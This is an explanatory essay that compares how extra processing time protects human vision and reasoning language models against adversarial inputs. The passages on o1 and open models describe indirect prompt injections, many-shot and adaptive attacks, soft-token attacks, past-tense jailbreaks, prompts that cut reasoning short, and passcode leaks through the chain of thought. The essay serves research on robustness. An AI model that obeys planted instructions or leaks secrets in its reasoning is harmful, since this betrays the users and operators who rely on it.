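# Visual recurrence and chain-of-thought reasoning as sources of adversarial robustness, and how they differ

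## Adversarial inputs, visual recurrence and chain of thought

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a system to keep giving correct outputs when someone has altered its inputs to cause a mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the subject from a first known instance in 1988, through work on spam filters in 2004, to 2013, when two groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation could produce inputs that neural networks misclassify. Many of the defences proposed since then failed against stronger attacks. Adversarial training, one of the more durable defences, adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data, so the defender needs some idea in advance of what the attack will look like. Giving a system extra processing time does not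 require this knowledge, and two separate lines of research suggest that it helps.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered a photograph of a spider so that image classifiers would label it a snake, then showed it to people for less than a tenth of a second. Viewers often took it for a snake. People who look at it for longer see a spider, though the evidence for this particular photograph is an emailed survey of 13 participants after the experiment.

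The other concerns reasoning models, which are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 models a factual question and a web page that contained the answer. The page also contained planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". A model that reasons only briefly may output that word, but after longer reasoning it tends to ignore the planted text and answer the question.

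In both cases, a manipulated input produces a wrong response when the system has little time and a correct one when it has more. The two effects may share a mechanism, or the resemblance may be superficial. Determining which requires knowing what the attacker changes and what each system does with the extra time.

### Perturbations and attackers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses by optimisation to cause a mistake. To attack an image classifier, the attacker often picks a target label, such as "snake", and searches near the original picture X for a picture X′ to which the classifier assigns a high probability of that label. Elsayed and colleagues write this as minimising −log P(target | X′) while holding ‖X′ − X‖∞ equal to ε, the perturbation size, which is the most that any one pixel value may change. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters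 can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the probability of "snake", adjust every pixel slightly to raise that probability, and repeat.

A value of ε is hard to interpret without its norm and pixel scale. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. On that scale, Elsayed and colleagues used an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 32 for pictures like the spider, which is large enough for a viewer to notice. Zaremba and colleagues report a limit of 16/255 in the same norm for one set of images, which is 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and so half as large. Other studies use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit lets an attacker change a few pixels a great deal, so it allows quite different attacks from an ℓ∞ limit of the same numerical size.

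The definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to be invisible, or people to disagree with the machine. Elsayed and colleagues insist on this because adversarial examples for humans would otherwise be impossible by definition. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the clean photograph, assuming that a small perturbation does not change the true class.

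Attackers also differ in their access to the target:

- A **white-box attack** uses full knowledge of the target's internals, including its parameters.
- A **black-box attack** uses only the target's answers to inputs that the attacker submits.
- A **transfer attack** uses a perturbation that the attacker built on a different system, in the hope that the target makes the same mistake.

Vassilev and colleagues divide the field a little differently, placing a range of "gray-box" attacks between the extremes and treating transfer as a technique for attackers with restricted access. Transfer has its own entry here because Elsayed and colleagues used it to attack human vision. They optimised their pictures against artificial networks because nobody can compute gradients through a living brain. This leaves two possible readings of the spider case, and Elsayed and colleagues offer both. People with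 time to look may be fundamentally more robust because of lateral and top-down connections in the brain, or they may remain highly vulnerable, but to perturbations that an attacker cannot find using feedforward networks.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on the particular target's defences. This is the hardest test of a defence, and a transfer attack on human vision can only approximate it.

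### From the retina to IT cortex

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain. They then travel through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) describe this route, mainly from work on monkeys, in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* In humans, the likely counterpart of IT cortex lies in and around the lateral occipital cortex.

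A spider produces a different pattern on the retina each time it moves, turns or comes closer, and these patterns are thoroughly mixed up with those that other objects produce. Each area of the pathway transforms the representation it receives into a more usable form, without adding information about the object. By IT cortex, the patterns for different objects are separate enough that a weighted sum of neurons' responses, followed by a threshold, can distinguish a spider from a snake. A perturbation therefore causes an error if it pushes the IT pattern for a spider across the threshold to the snake side.

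The feedforward sweep is the first pass of activity from the eye through the visual areas, before feedback can act. It reaches IT cortex roughly a tenth of a second after the image appears. But the visual cortex contains many more feedback connections than feedforward ones, and the two kinds connect different layers. Each area has six layers. Feedforward signals leave from the upper layers of one area and arrive in layer 4 of the next, while feedback signals leave from the lower layers and arrive above and below layer 4 in the earlier area. Lateral connections link neurons within the same area.

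Lateral and feedback connections together make a network recurrent, meaning that its activity at one moment shapes its activity at the next. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain recurrence with a network of three areas. The image first passes through all three in order. At the next time step, each area updates its activity using additional input from its own previous output and that of the areas above it. Engineers can "unroll" such a network by drawing each time step as a new set of areas, which turns it into a deep feedforward network whose connection weights repeat from step to step. A recurrent network can therefore perform a longer computation by running for longer, without additional neurons, whereas a feedforward network has a fixed number of steps.

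Neuroscientists disagree about how much recurrence visual recognition needs. DiCarlo and colleagues compare the feedforward account to a car assembly line, where each area does its share of the work and passes the product on. They compare the recurrent account to an army, in which foot soldiers report uncertain observations to officers, who see more of the field and direct them where to look again. Their working hypothesis for rapid recognition is largely feedforward, while Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue that the recurrent algorithm is fundamentally better. Recurrence may be especially useful for perturbed images, because later areas could correct misleading evidence from early areas, but a confident misinterpretation in later areas could equally well reinforce the error.

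### What a mask interrupts

Feedforward and recurrent activity overlap in the same areas soon after the first sweep, so an experimenter cannot record one without the other. Backward masking can help separate them. The experimenter shows an image briefly and then, almost at once, a high-contrast pattern in the same place. The image's feedforward sweep stays ahead of the mask, but feedback about the image returns to early areas that are already responding to the mask, where little activity from the image remains for it to act on. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*. The mask follows the image after 17 milliseconds in one condition and 600 in the other, and they attribute the difference in brain activity to recurrence.

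The reasoning also leads to a prediction about behaviour, which *The power of the feed-forward sweep* presents as a test. If people's earliest responses depend on the sweep alone, a mask should not affect those responses, even when it follows the image very closely.

All of this assumes that the mask leaves the feedforward sweep intact, which is disputed. *Beyond core object recognition* describes competing explanations of masking. In one, the mask travels through a fast visual channel and catches up with the image, which travels through a slow one, so recurrence plays no part. In others, the mask disrupts top-down feedback or suppresses the image through lateral inhibition, either of which would interrupt recurrence. *Feedforward and feedback processes in vision* (Kafaligonul, Breitmeyer and Öğmen, 2015) introduces a collection of papers that includes a model of masking with both feedforward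 and feedback contributions, and another paper that questions whether the distinction is useful to experimenters at all.

A second difficulty, specific to comparing a glimpse with a long look, is that the long look provides new visual input as well as more recurrent processing of the same input. People normally rest their eyes on one point for 200 to 500 milliseconds before moving them, so over several seconds the sharp centre of vision lands on the spider's legs and then on its body. Better performance after a long look is therefore consistent with a benefit from recurrence, but it could also come from the new input.

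### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text, and computes again. The chain of thought is the text that the model writes in this way as intermediate steps before its answer. If x is the prompt, c the chain of thought and y the answer, then

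P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) · P(y | x, c),

where P(c | x) is itself a product with one factor for each token, P(cₜ | x, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁). Each token depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it, and the answer depends on the prompt and the whole chain.

A chain of thought is sampled at random, so the same attack on the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and researchers report a success rate over many samples. Everything that influences the answer passes through the prompt or the written text. The software stores internal activations from earlier tokens to save work, but with the model's weights fixed, the tokens determine those activations. A false step, once written, becomes part of the input for every later step. The text may still not explain the answer accurately.

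Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher numerical reward. For reasoning models, the reward commonly depends on whether the final answer is correct, so training favours intermediate steps that tend to lead to correct answers, often without grading the steps themselves.

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model does on one input. For these models, it depends mostly on the length of the chain of thought. Some language models instead use latent reasoning, in which they do the extra computation in their internal activations without writing intermediate text. Latent reasoning seems closer to what the visual cortex does.

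The planted web-page text is a prompt injection, meaning instructions that a third party has placed in material a model reads. Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect, to distinguish it from an attack that the model's own user types in. It works because a language model receives its instructions and data together as one run of text. To resist it, the model needs a security specification, which is a rule about what to disregard or refuse, either stated in the prompt or learned in training. For example, in their arithmetic tasks, Zaremba and colleagues tell the model to ignore anything between two markers, then let the attacker write anything there.

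The two opening cases share an outline but pose different problems. The viewer of the perturbed spider has to answer a question of fact, which requires only knowing what spiders look like. A model given the planted instruction can represent every word correctly and still fail by treating it as a command. Perturbed images shown to a reasoning model that accepts pictures are closer to the human case, so they are more informative for the comparison than their small share of the literature would suggest.

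### Three views of the resemblance

Zaremba and colleagues argue that extra processing time protects language models from adversarial inputs, and Elsayed and colleagues raise the possibility that it also protects people. The simplest view, which goes further than either group does, is that a single principle covers both, because a longer computation gives each system a chance to correct its first response.

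A different view is that written-out reasoning is a separate and more exposed mechanism, because an attacker may be able to read or influence the steps. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that earlier work on language models implicitly assumed the steps stay hidden from the attacker.

The remaining view is that robustness comes mostly from the underlying representation. In this view, extra time mainly amplifies a system's base robustness, which is how well it represents attacked inputs before it gets that time. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a version of this view for models, in which inference-time compute helps more the closer the components of an attacked input are to the training data.

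These views can all be partly right, but they differ in ways that can be tested. They differ on what an additional step computes, including whether a cycle of neural activity is comparable to a written sentence, and on whether time alone is enough or training must first make the steps useful. If time itself protects, even a model with poor base robustness should gain from longer reasoning, whereas if the representation view is right, it should gain little. An attacker who adapts to the extra processing is a challenge for all three views, especially the claim that time protects. Latent reasoning is relevant to the worry about exposure because a model that writes no steps gives an attacker none to read, although its internal activations may still be open to a white-box attack.

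## The view that more processing time protects both systems

If processing time itself protects a system, an attack should succeed less often when the system spends longer on the same input, whatever the processing consists of. Most of the support for this view comes from Elsayed and colleagues' experiment on people and Zaremba and colleagues' experiments on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

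### A 63-millisecond glimpse

To attack viewers whose brains they could not inspect, Elsayed and colleagues optimised each picture against ten feedforward image classifiers at once. They combined the classifiers' probabilities Pₖ for a label y into a geometric mean,

P_ens(y | X) ∝ exp( (1/10) Σₖ log Pₖ(y | X) ),

which stays low if even one classifier gives the label a very low probability. At each step, they changed every pixel value by 2, on the 0-to-255 scale, in the direction that raised the target's probability, and then cut back any total change larger than ε = 32. For the main task, they kept a picture only if it fooled all ten classifiers. A perturbation that exploits the quirks of one network rarely passes this filter, so those that remain have a better chance of working on a system outside the set. On two classifiers that played no part in the optimisation, the attacks succeeded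 between 57% and 89% of the time.

Thirty-eight people then saw the pictures on a laboratory screen. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each, and the viewer pressed one of two buttons. Viewers had more than two seconds after the last pattern to answer, so the experiment limited how long they could see the picture but barely limited how long they could think about it.

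A perturbation adds clutter to a picture, and clutter alone could cause mistakes. As a control, the experimenters turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version has the same contrast and texture but no longer lines up with the object's edges, and it changed the two held-back classifiers' answers at most about 1.5% of the time. In another condition, the picture showed something from neither class, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation towards "cat" or "dog", and the viewer still had to choose between the two. These perturbations were larger (ε = 40) and had to fool only seven of the ten classifiers. If they only degraded the picture, viewers should choose the two classes equally often.

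In the forced-error task, people chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs, most strongly with spiders and snakes. In the ordinary task, they made more mistakes on perturbed pictures than on clean or flipped ones. With cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on flipped ones. The difference from the flipped control was clear for cats and dogs and for vegetables (p < 0.001), and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The forced-error result is more convincing because clutter cannot explain why people prefer the particular wrong answer that the attacker picked.

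The effect on people was small, however. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data and estimated that the attack raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped control. The held-back classifiers failed on most of the pictures. People therefore resist most of the attack's effect on classifiers even when they get only a glimpse, and a longer look cannot explain that part of their robustness. Some of it may arise because the attack is harder to transfer to people, since the held-back classifiers resemble the original ten far more closely than a brain does.

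### What a longer look changes

The experiment had no matching condition in which people viewed the pictures without a time limit. Elsayed and colleagues chose a perturbation size that they judged would leave each picture's class obvious to anyone with time, and they invited readers to check this against the printed examples. For the featured spider, they also had the email survey of 13 participants. Only six people had viewed that picture briefly in the experiment, and four of them called it a snake.

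A reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper suggested measuring how people perform as the time limit rises or falls. This would have directly tested whether more time protects people, but the published version has no such experiment. It does include a related analysis of response times in the forced-error condition. When the experimenters sorted the trials into thirds by speed, the bias towards the targeted class was significant among the fastest answers but not among the slowest. This fits the idea that more time protects people, but the viewers set their own pace, so a more effective perturbation could have produced both a quick answer and a biased one. The experimenters interpreted the fast answers as a sign of confidence.

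Veerabadran and colleagues later ran a version of the cat-and-dog task with no time limit. The 50 participants made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. This 4.6-point gap is within the 4 to 9 points that the same group estimated for brief viewing, so the comparison does not show that longer viewing removes the effect of the attack. The comparison is rough because the participants were different people, recruited online, who saw only one of the three pairs. To explain the remaining errors, the group suggests that a perturbation as large as ε = 32 may cover parts of the picture that people need, in which case looking longer would not recover them. They also found that much smaller perturbations can bias people's choices when viewing time is unlimited.

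Pictures that were not optimised to mislead provide better evidence that the effect of time is graded. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) showed people clean, noisy and blurred pictures of objects from eight categories. Each picture appeared for one of six durations between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Accuracy rose from about 40% at 17 milliseconds (chance was 12.5%) to about 95% on clean pictures, 91% on noisy ones and 87% on blurred ones at the longest exposure. At short exposures, accuracy suffered most on blurred pictures, and the experimenters speculate that filling in lost detail needs more top-down processing than filtering out noise.

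*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes a similar drop in accuracy when viewing time falls from 150 to 40 milliseconds, and lists several possible reasons why people need the extra time. Recurrent processing might need longer to run, people might move their eyes to inspect each part of the object, or the visual system might need to collect more information from a noisy signal. Eye movements are an unlikely cause of this drop, because people normally hold their gaze for at least 200 milliseconds. Recurrence and information collection are harder to separate, because the brain may use recurrent circuits to collect the information.

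### Two explanations for a fading attack

Elsayed and colleagues give two explanations for why a longer look might make the attack fade. Recurrence might correct the first impression, or it might only change what the visual system computes, so that a perturbation built on feedforward networks no longer works on it.

Let fₜ be the function that takes a picture X to the answer a viewer gives after looking for time t, and let δ be the perturbation that an attacker found using feedforward classifiers. The experiment measures how often fₜ(X + δ) is wrong for that particular δ. Robustness in the stricter sense depends on the worst case, which is whether any perturbation of size ε or less would make fₜ wrong. As t grows, fₜ may become less similar to the classifiers used to find δ, which would lower the measured error without improving the worst case. Longer viewing would offer a model for defending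 machines only if it improved the worst case, because otherwise a defender gains nothing once the attacker has a better copy of the target.

Both explanations assume that a brief, masked picture makes human vision work more like a feedforward network. Klein and colleagues tested a consequence of this assumption. If it holds, people and networks should agree best about which pictures are hard when viewing is brief, and then diverge as recurrent processing takes effect. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

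κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance given how accurate each of them is. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Across ten networks, agreement with people was close to 0 at 8.3 milliseconds, when viewers could barely see anything, then rose with exposure and never exceeded the level of about 0.4 known from earlier work with longer presentations. There was no early peak.

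This is some evidence against the idea that people start out processing an image like a feedforward network and become less like one as processing continues. It is not conclusive, because kappa tends to rise when two observers become similarly accurate, and because none of the pictures had an adversarial perturbation. Klein and colleagues also estimate that, despite the mask, up to 200 milliseconds of recurrent processing could have taken place before people responded.

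### Longer reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini

Zaremba and colleagues could test the effect of time better because they could ask the same model to reason more or less about the same input. They varied the amount of reasoning they requested and, for most attacks, the attacker's resources.

Their simplest tasks are adding or multiplying two numbers and solving problems from a mathematics benchmark called MATH. The chart captions describe the numbers as four-digit, but the task descriptions and worked examples all use two-digit numbers. The model is instructed to ignore any text between two markers. The attacker writes that text and tries to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. These goals are deliberately artificial. Each problem has one right answer and the prompt states the rule in full, so it is clear whether an attack worked.

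One attack fills the space between the markers with many examples of the wrong behaviour, relying on the model's tendency to continue a pattern. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length of attack the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, however, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and became less successful only with still more reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the rise to the computation this attack requires, since the model has to solve the problem before it can multiply the answer by seven. Extra processing time can therefore help a model carry out an attacker's instruction as well as reject it.

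In a second, adaptive attack, another language model wrote an attack, received a description of the target's response, and tried again, up to 25 times. More reasoning by the target again reduced the success rate on the arithmetic tasks and on the web pages with planted instructions, where the rate fell to zero in most settings. In a more elaborate browsing task, the experimenters placed the attack in the last of a series of web results and repeated it up to 256 times. The repetition made little difference, possibly because other messages came between the web page and the model's final answer.

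The most powerful attack used soft tokens. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding vector. A soft token is a vector that the attacker chooses freely, so it need not correspond to any word. An ordinary user cannot insert one, but a white-box attacker can optimise it by following gradients. The experimenters collected normal chains of thought for a set of training problems. They then adjusted the soft token to maximise the probability that the model would write each chain and follow it with the attacker's answer, and tested it on new problems.

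This objective rewards an attack for leaving the reasoning intact and changing only the conclusion. In one example, the model works soundly through an algebra problem to the correct answer, 259, notes that it should ignore the text between the markers, and then answers 42. Even so, longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate in nearly all of the soft-token tasks. Unrestricted vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the usual length, and attacks using a modest number of them succeeded almost every time. The experimenters therefore also tested soft tokens capped at the average length of real ones. Reasoning also helped against these, but attacks with enough capped tokens still succeeded often at the levels of reasoning tested, and the experimenters were less sure that they had found the strongest version of this attack.

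### Perturbed images and a reasoning model

One of Zaremba and colleagues' experiments resembles the human case. They showed perturbed photographs to a version of o1 that accepts images and asked it to name the object from a list of labels in the prompt. The photographs came from Attack-Bard, a dataset whose perturbations were optimised against Google's Bard model under an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. These perturbations transfer well to other models, and fooled OpenAI's earlier vision model, GPT-4V, 45% of the time. o1's accuracy on the perturbed photographs rose consistently as it reasoned more. Its accuracy also generally rose on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

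However, accuracy also rose on the clean versions of the Attack-Bard photographs. Part of the improvement may therefore be a general gain in recognising objects, and only the rest would be protection against the attack. The experiment also used a fixed set of pictures, so it could not compare stronger and weaker attackers, and it is the only place where the experimenters acknowledge using special prompting. Longer reasoning clearly helped this model name objects in attacked pictures, but the evidence that it helped against the attack in particular is weaker.

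Later work broadly supports the result for text. Wu and colleagues found that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning, but *Get RICH or Die Scaling* summarises the original findings as a benefit that weakens when attackers have access to the model's gradients or can use images.

### Human attackers

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content policies, without knowing which of five levels of reasoning the model was using. At each level they continued until they had 20 successful prompts, and the experimenters then tested those prompts at the other four levels.

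| Requested level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The middle three levels barely differ, and small samples could explain much of the irregularity. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an average over 20 successes would have a standard error of roughly a fifth of its value, or about 2 attempts at the lowest level and 5 at the highest. The difference between the extremes is then about twice its own standard error, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. Transferred prompts also succeeded less often at higher levels, with most of the improvement at the first three. Attackers' success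 approached zero in arithmetic, but it did not on either measure here, and a person willing to make 23 attempts could still expect to succeed.

### Where more reasoning did not help

Longer reasoning failed most clearly on requests for harmful information. It improved responses almost steadily against a standard collection of 35 known techniques for getting around a model's rules, applied to 60 forbidden requests. But an attacking language model that could rewrite each request freely succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Similarly, putting the requests in the past tense raised a static attack's success rate from less than 5% to as much as 25%, and extra reasoning gave no clear protection.

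Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity in the rules. Much of the requested information has legitimate uses, so an attacker who removes the harmful intent from a question may end up with one the policy permits. The automatic grader still compares the answer with the original request and counts it as a success for the attacker. Their examples support this explanation, although they do not report how many of the successes it covers. It also fits the results from human attackers, who targeted content policies too. But in that test expert human judges decided which responses were violations, and longer reasoning did help.

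Another kind of attack tries to reduce the amount of reasoning. The experimenters found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less than usual, which made it vulnerable to attacks it would otherwise have resisted. The larger o1-preview was much less susceptible to this prompt. An operator can detect such an attack by watching for unusually short reasoning. In most of the other experiments, the attacks did not shorten the reasoning, so shortened reasoning does not explain the main results.

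At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the longest 5% of chains than in chains of median length. The experimenters describe models stuck in unproductive loops and warn that an attacker could try to cause them deliberately. The main finding concerns the amount of reasoning that the experimenters requested, so this result does not contradict it. Within one requested level, a confusing input may both lengthen the chain and cause the error, much as an effective perturbation may have made answers both quick and biased in the human experiment. Slower answers showed less bias in that experiment, which is the reverse of the pattern in the models. But the people and the models determined their own time in these comparisons, so neither pattern is good evidence about the effect of more time.

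### Four conditions for robustness

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data, and tell which instructions take priority.
2. A specification exists that settles what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows that specification, either from the prompt or from training.
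4. It can apply the specification to particular cases, including ones unlike anything in its training.

Their experiments tested only the last of these four conditions. They found that longer reasoning helps a model apply a specification but is not a complete solution. They compare the problem to a legal system, in which somebody has to write the law and a judge has to apply it. They studied whether judges do better with more time, and left the writing of the law to separate research. That is why they preferred tasks with artificial and complete rules, and it may also be why the results on harmful requests were so much worse than those on arithmetic.

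The list also limits what the human and machine results could have in common, because only its last condition has a counterpart for a person looking at a perturbed picture of a spider. That person has to apply a familiar category to a picture unlike any spider they have seen before, which resembles the ability that longer reasoning improved. If a single principle covers both systems, it probably concerns applying existing knowledge to unfamiliar inputs, and it would not cover the rest of what makes a language model safe.

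### What the two findings share

Both groups found resistance to attacks that the system had not trained on. Adversarial training, by contrast, minimises

E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ],

where L is the loss, f(t(x)) is the system's output on an altered input, and T is the set of alterations that the defender has chosen to prepare for. The people in the first study had no practice in resisting perturbations, and the o1 models had no training on the attacks in the second. That is an important similarity, and it is the main reason to hope that extra time could help against unforeseen attacks. It does not mean that training was irrelevant. The models had already learned to reason and had been through safety training, and the viewers had spent their lives looking at animals.

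The other similarity is a dose-response pattern, in which more processing time brings more protection. The evidence for it is more complete for reasoning models than for human vision. Zaremba and colleagues measured how protection changed with processing time in reasoning models, for many combinations of attack and task. Human viewers have been tested on adversarial images at only two viewing times, a glimpse and an unlimited look. The fuller curves for human vision come from images that are noisy or blurred, or that show objects in odd poses.

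Even two well-measured curves of the same shape would not establish a shared mechanism, because very different processes produce that shape. Consider a system that takes n independent readings of an input and answers by majority, where each reading is correct with probability p. If p is above one half, the chance of a wrong answer is at most

exp(−2n(p − ½)²),

which falls towards zero as n grows. Neither a visual cortex nor a chain of thought works like this, since each step in both depends on earlier ones. But a poll, a jury and a noisy sensor would all yield a similar curve. The example also shows how time can fail to protect. A stronger attack brings p closer to one half, so the system needs many more readings, and once p drops below one half, each extra reading makes the wrong answer more likely. Time then only amplifies an advantage or disadvantage that already exists in the individual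 readings. This is close to the prediction of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation adds the most robustness to models that are already robust.

The curves also mix protection with general improvement. People recognise clean pictures better when they see them for longer, and reasoning models solve most problems better when they reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues count this as an advantage, because most defences reduce performance on ordinary inputs. They also argue that their results don't come only from greater ability, since earlier work found that larger, more capable models did worse on similar tests of robustness. To isolate protection, one would check whether the gap in performance between clean and attacked inputs narrows as time increases. This is straightforward in the planted-instruction tasks, because a model hardly ever outputs the attacker's chosen word unless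 the attack has worked. Protection is harder to isolate in the picture tasks, where the human evidence includes a gap of 4.6 points that remained even with unlimited viewing time.

The image experiment on o1 is the closest match between the two literatures, and it leaves open the same alternative explanation as the human experiment because both used perturbations that attackers had optimised on other systems. Longer reasoning may have helped o1 correct a misleading first impression. Alternatively, it may have made o1's processing less like Bard's, so that a perturbation designed for Bard became less effective. In that case, longer reasoning might not have weakened a perturbation designed for o1 at its longest reasoning setting.

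## The view that written-out reasoning is a different and more exposed mechanism

The steps that give a reasoning model time to correct itself may also make it more exposed to attack in three ways. The attacker's input may influence the processing again at every step, and the attacker may be able to read the intermediate state or add to it. If written-out reasoning is a different kind of mechanism from visual recurrence, the two should differ in at least one of these ways.

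### Input that acts at every step

Every token in a chain of thought depends on the whole prompt, so any text that an attacker planted in the prompt can influence each reasoning step. Each step gives the model another chance to recognise the planted text as an attack, but also another chance to follow it.

As long as a perturbed picture stays in sight, the perturbation keeps driving V1 and the areas above it as recurrent processing continues. Any feedback that corrects the first impression has to work against this steady input. If repeated exposure to the attacker's input were enough to make extra time harmful, people should get worse at naming perturbed pictures the longer they look. None of the experiments on human viewers found this.

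The two systems differ in how long the input stays available. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, viewers had to answer from the brain activity left by a brief picture. A language model normally has access to its whole prompt until it answers. Deleting the planted text halfway through the chain would match masking more closely, because the model could then rely only on what it had already written.

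### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI hides the chains of thought of the o1 models that Zaremba and colleagues tested. Wu and colleagues asked what happens when an attacker can see the chain, as is possible with open models and some commercial services, such as xAI's Grok. They tested 12 open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and used budget forcing to set the length of reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. When a chain reaches its budget, the software inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:". If the model starts to end its reasoning early, the software inserts "Wait," and the model continues.

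The prompt injection test used 500 prompts. Each contains a task, such as explaining a statute, and accompanying text that hides an unrelated question, such as what a book is mostly made of. The prompt tells the model to take instructions only from the task description, so the model passes if it doesn't answer the question. A second test used 570 prompts that contain a secret passcode and a message designed to extract it. A third used 450 harmful requests, which the model should refuse.

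The experimenters scored each test in two ways. They first looked only at the final answer, which is all an attacker could see if the chain were hidden. They then looked only at the chain, and counted a failure if the forbidden material appeared anywhere in it.

| Share of attacks resisted, from the shortest to the longest reasoning | Final answer only | Chain only |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a planted instruction | QwQ-32B: about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90% to under 20% |
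| Keeping a passcode secret | QwQ-32B: about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: down by roughly 60% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: steady at about 70% | Down by 20% to 40% across models |

The most striking figures in the two columns come from different models, so they don't show one model improving in one column and worsening in the other. But on average across all 12 models, more reasoning made the final answers safer or left them about the same, while the reasoning chains became less safe on all three tests. Wu and colleagues call the decline in the chains' safety an inverse scaling law. They attribute the improvement in final answers mainly to the explicit rule in the prompt, which a model with more room to reason is more likely to identify and apply.

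They also give a mathematical reason to expect the chains to get worse. Let pᵢ be the probability that token i is one that counts as a failure, given the prompt and a chain that has been clean so far. A chain of L tokens stays clean with probability

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_L).

If every pᵢ is at least p, this product is at most (1 − p)^L, so

Pr(at least one failure in L tokens) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L.

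The tokens do not have to be independent, because each pᵢ already accounts for the earlier ones. If p is 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens, 10% over 1,000 and 80% over 16,000.

The weak point is the assumption that the risk never drops below p. A model that has recognised a planted question and decided to ignore it may be much less likely to answer it later. If the risk per token started at 0.0001 and halved every 1,000 tokens, the chance of a failure would level off at about 13%, however long the chain. The bound therefore assumes that reasoning never reduces the risk, which is the point in dispute.

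A more basic objection is that this measure cannot improve as the chain grows, because nothing the model writes later can remove a forbidden token. Under budget forcing, the model does not know its budget, so the first 100 tokens of a long chain come from the same distribution as those of a short one. The chance of at least one failure must therefore rise with length or stay level, even for a model that corrects every false step. Only the size of the drop in robustness is informative, and even that is hard to interpret for the injection test. The planted questions are harmless, and a chain that mentions "paper" while explaining why the model should ignore the question would presumably count as a failure.

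The same scoring rule would make longer viewing look dangerous too. If researchers recorded from a viewer's IT cortex and counted a failure if the activity ever crossed to the "snake" side of the threshold, every extra moment of looking would add to the failures, even if the viewer always ended up seeing a spider. Researchers instead judge people by their final answer, and by that standard longer reasoning also helped the open models.

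Still, Wu and colleagues point out that a failure in the chain can matter in itself, depending on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the model's final output, so a stray answer in the chain is of little use. But an attacker who wants a passcode succeeds as soon as it appears anywhere they can read it. Harmful requests are similar, since the chain may contain dangerous instructions that the final answer leaves out. In these cases, longer visible reasoning does make the model less secure, and the one-way measure is the right one because the attacker keeps whatever they have read.

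Human vision has no obvious equivalent of such a leak. A person deciding whether a picture shows a spider or a snake has no secret to protect, and an attacker who learned that the person had briefly leaned towards "snake" would gain nothing immediately. The attacker might use that knowledge to design the next picture, but that would be an adaptive attack rather than a leak. A brain's intermediate states are hard to read, but an attacker with full access to an artificial recurrent vision network can read all of its activations, so part of the contrast is between brains and software rather than between recurrence and written-out reasoning.

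Hiding the chain reduces this exposure but does not eliminate it. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest in which participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. Both models revealed it at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Adding to the chain of thought

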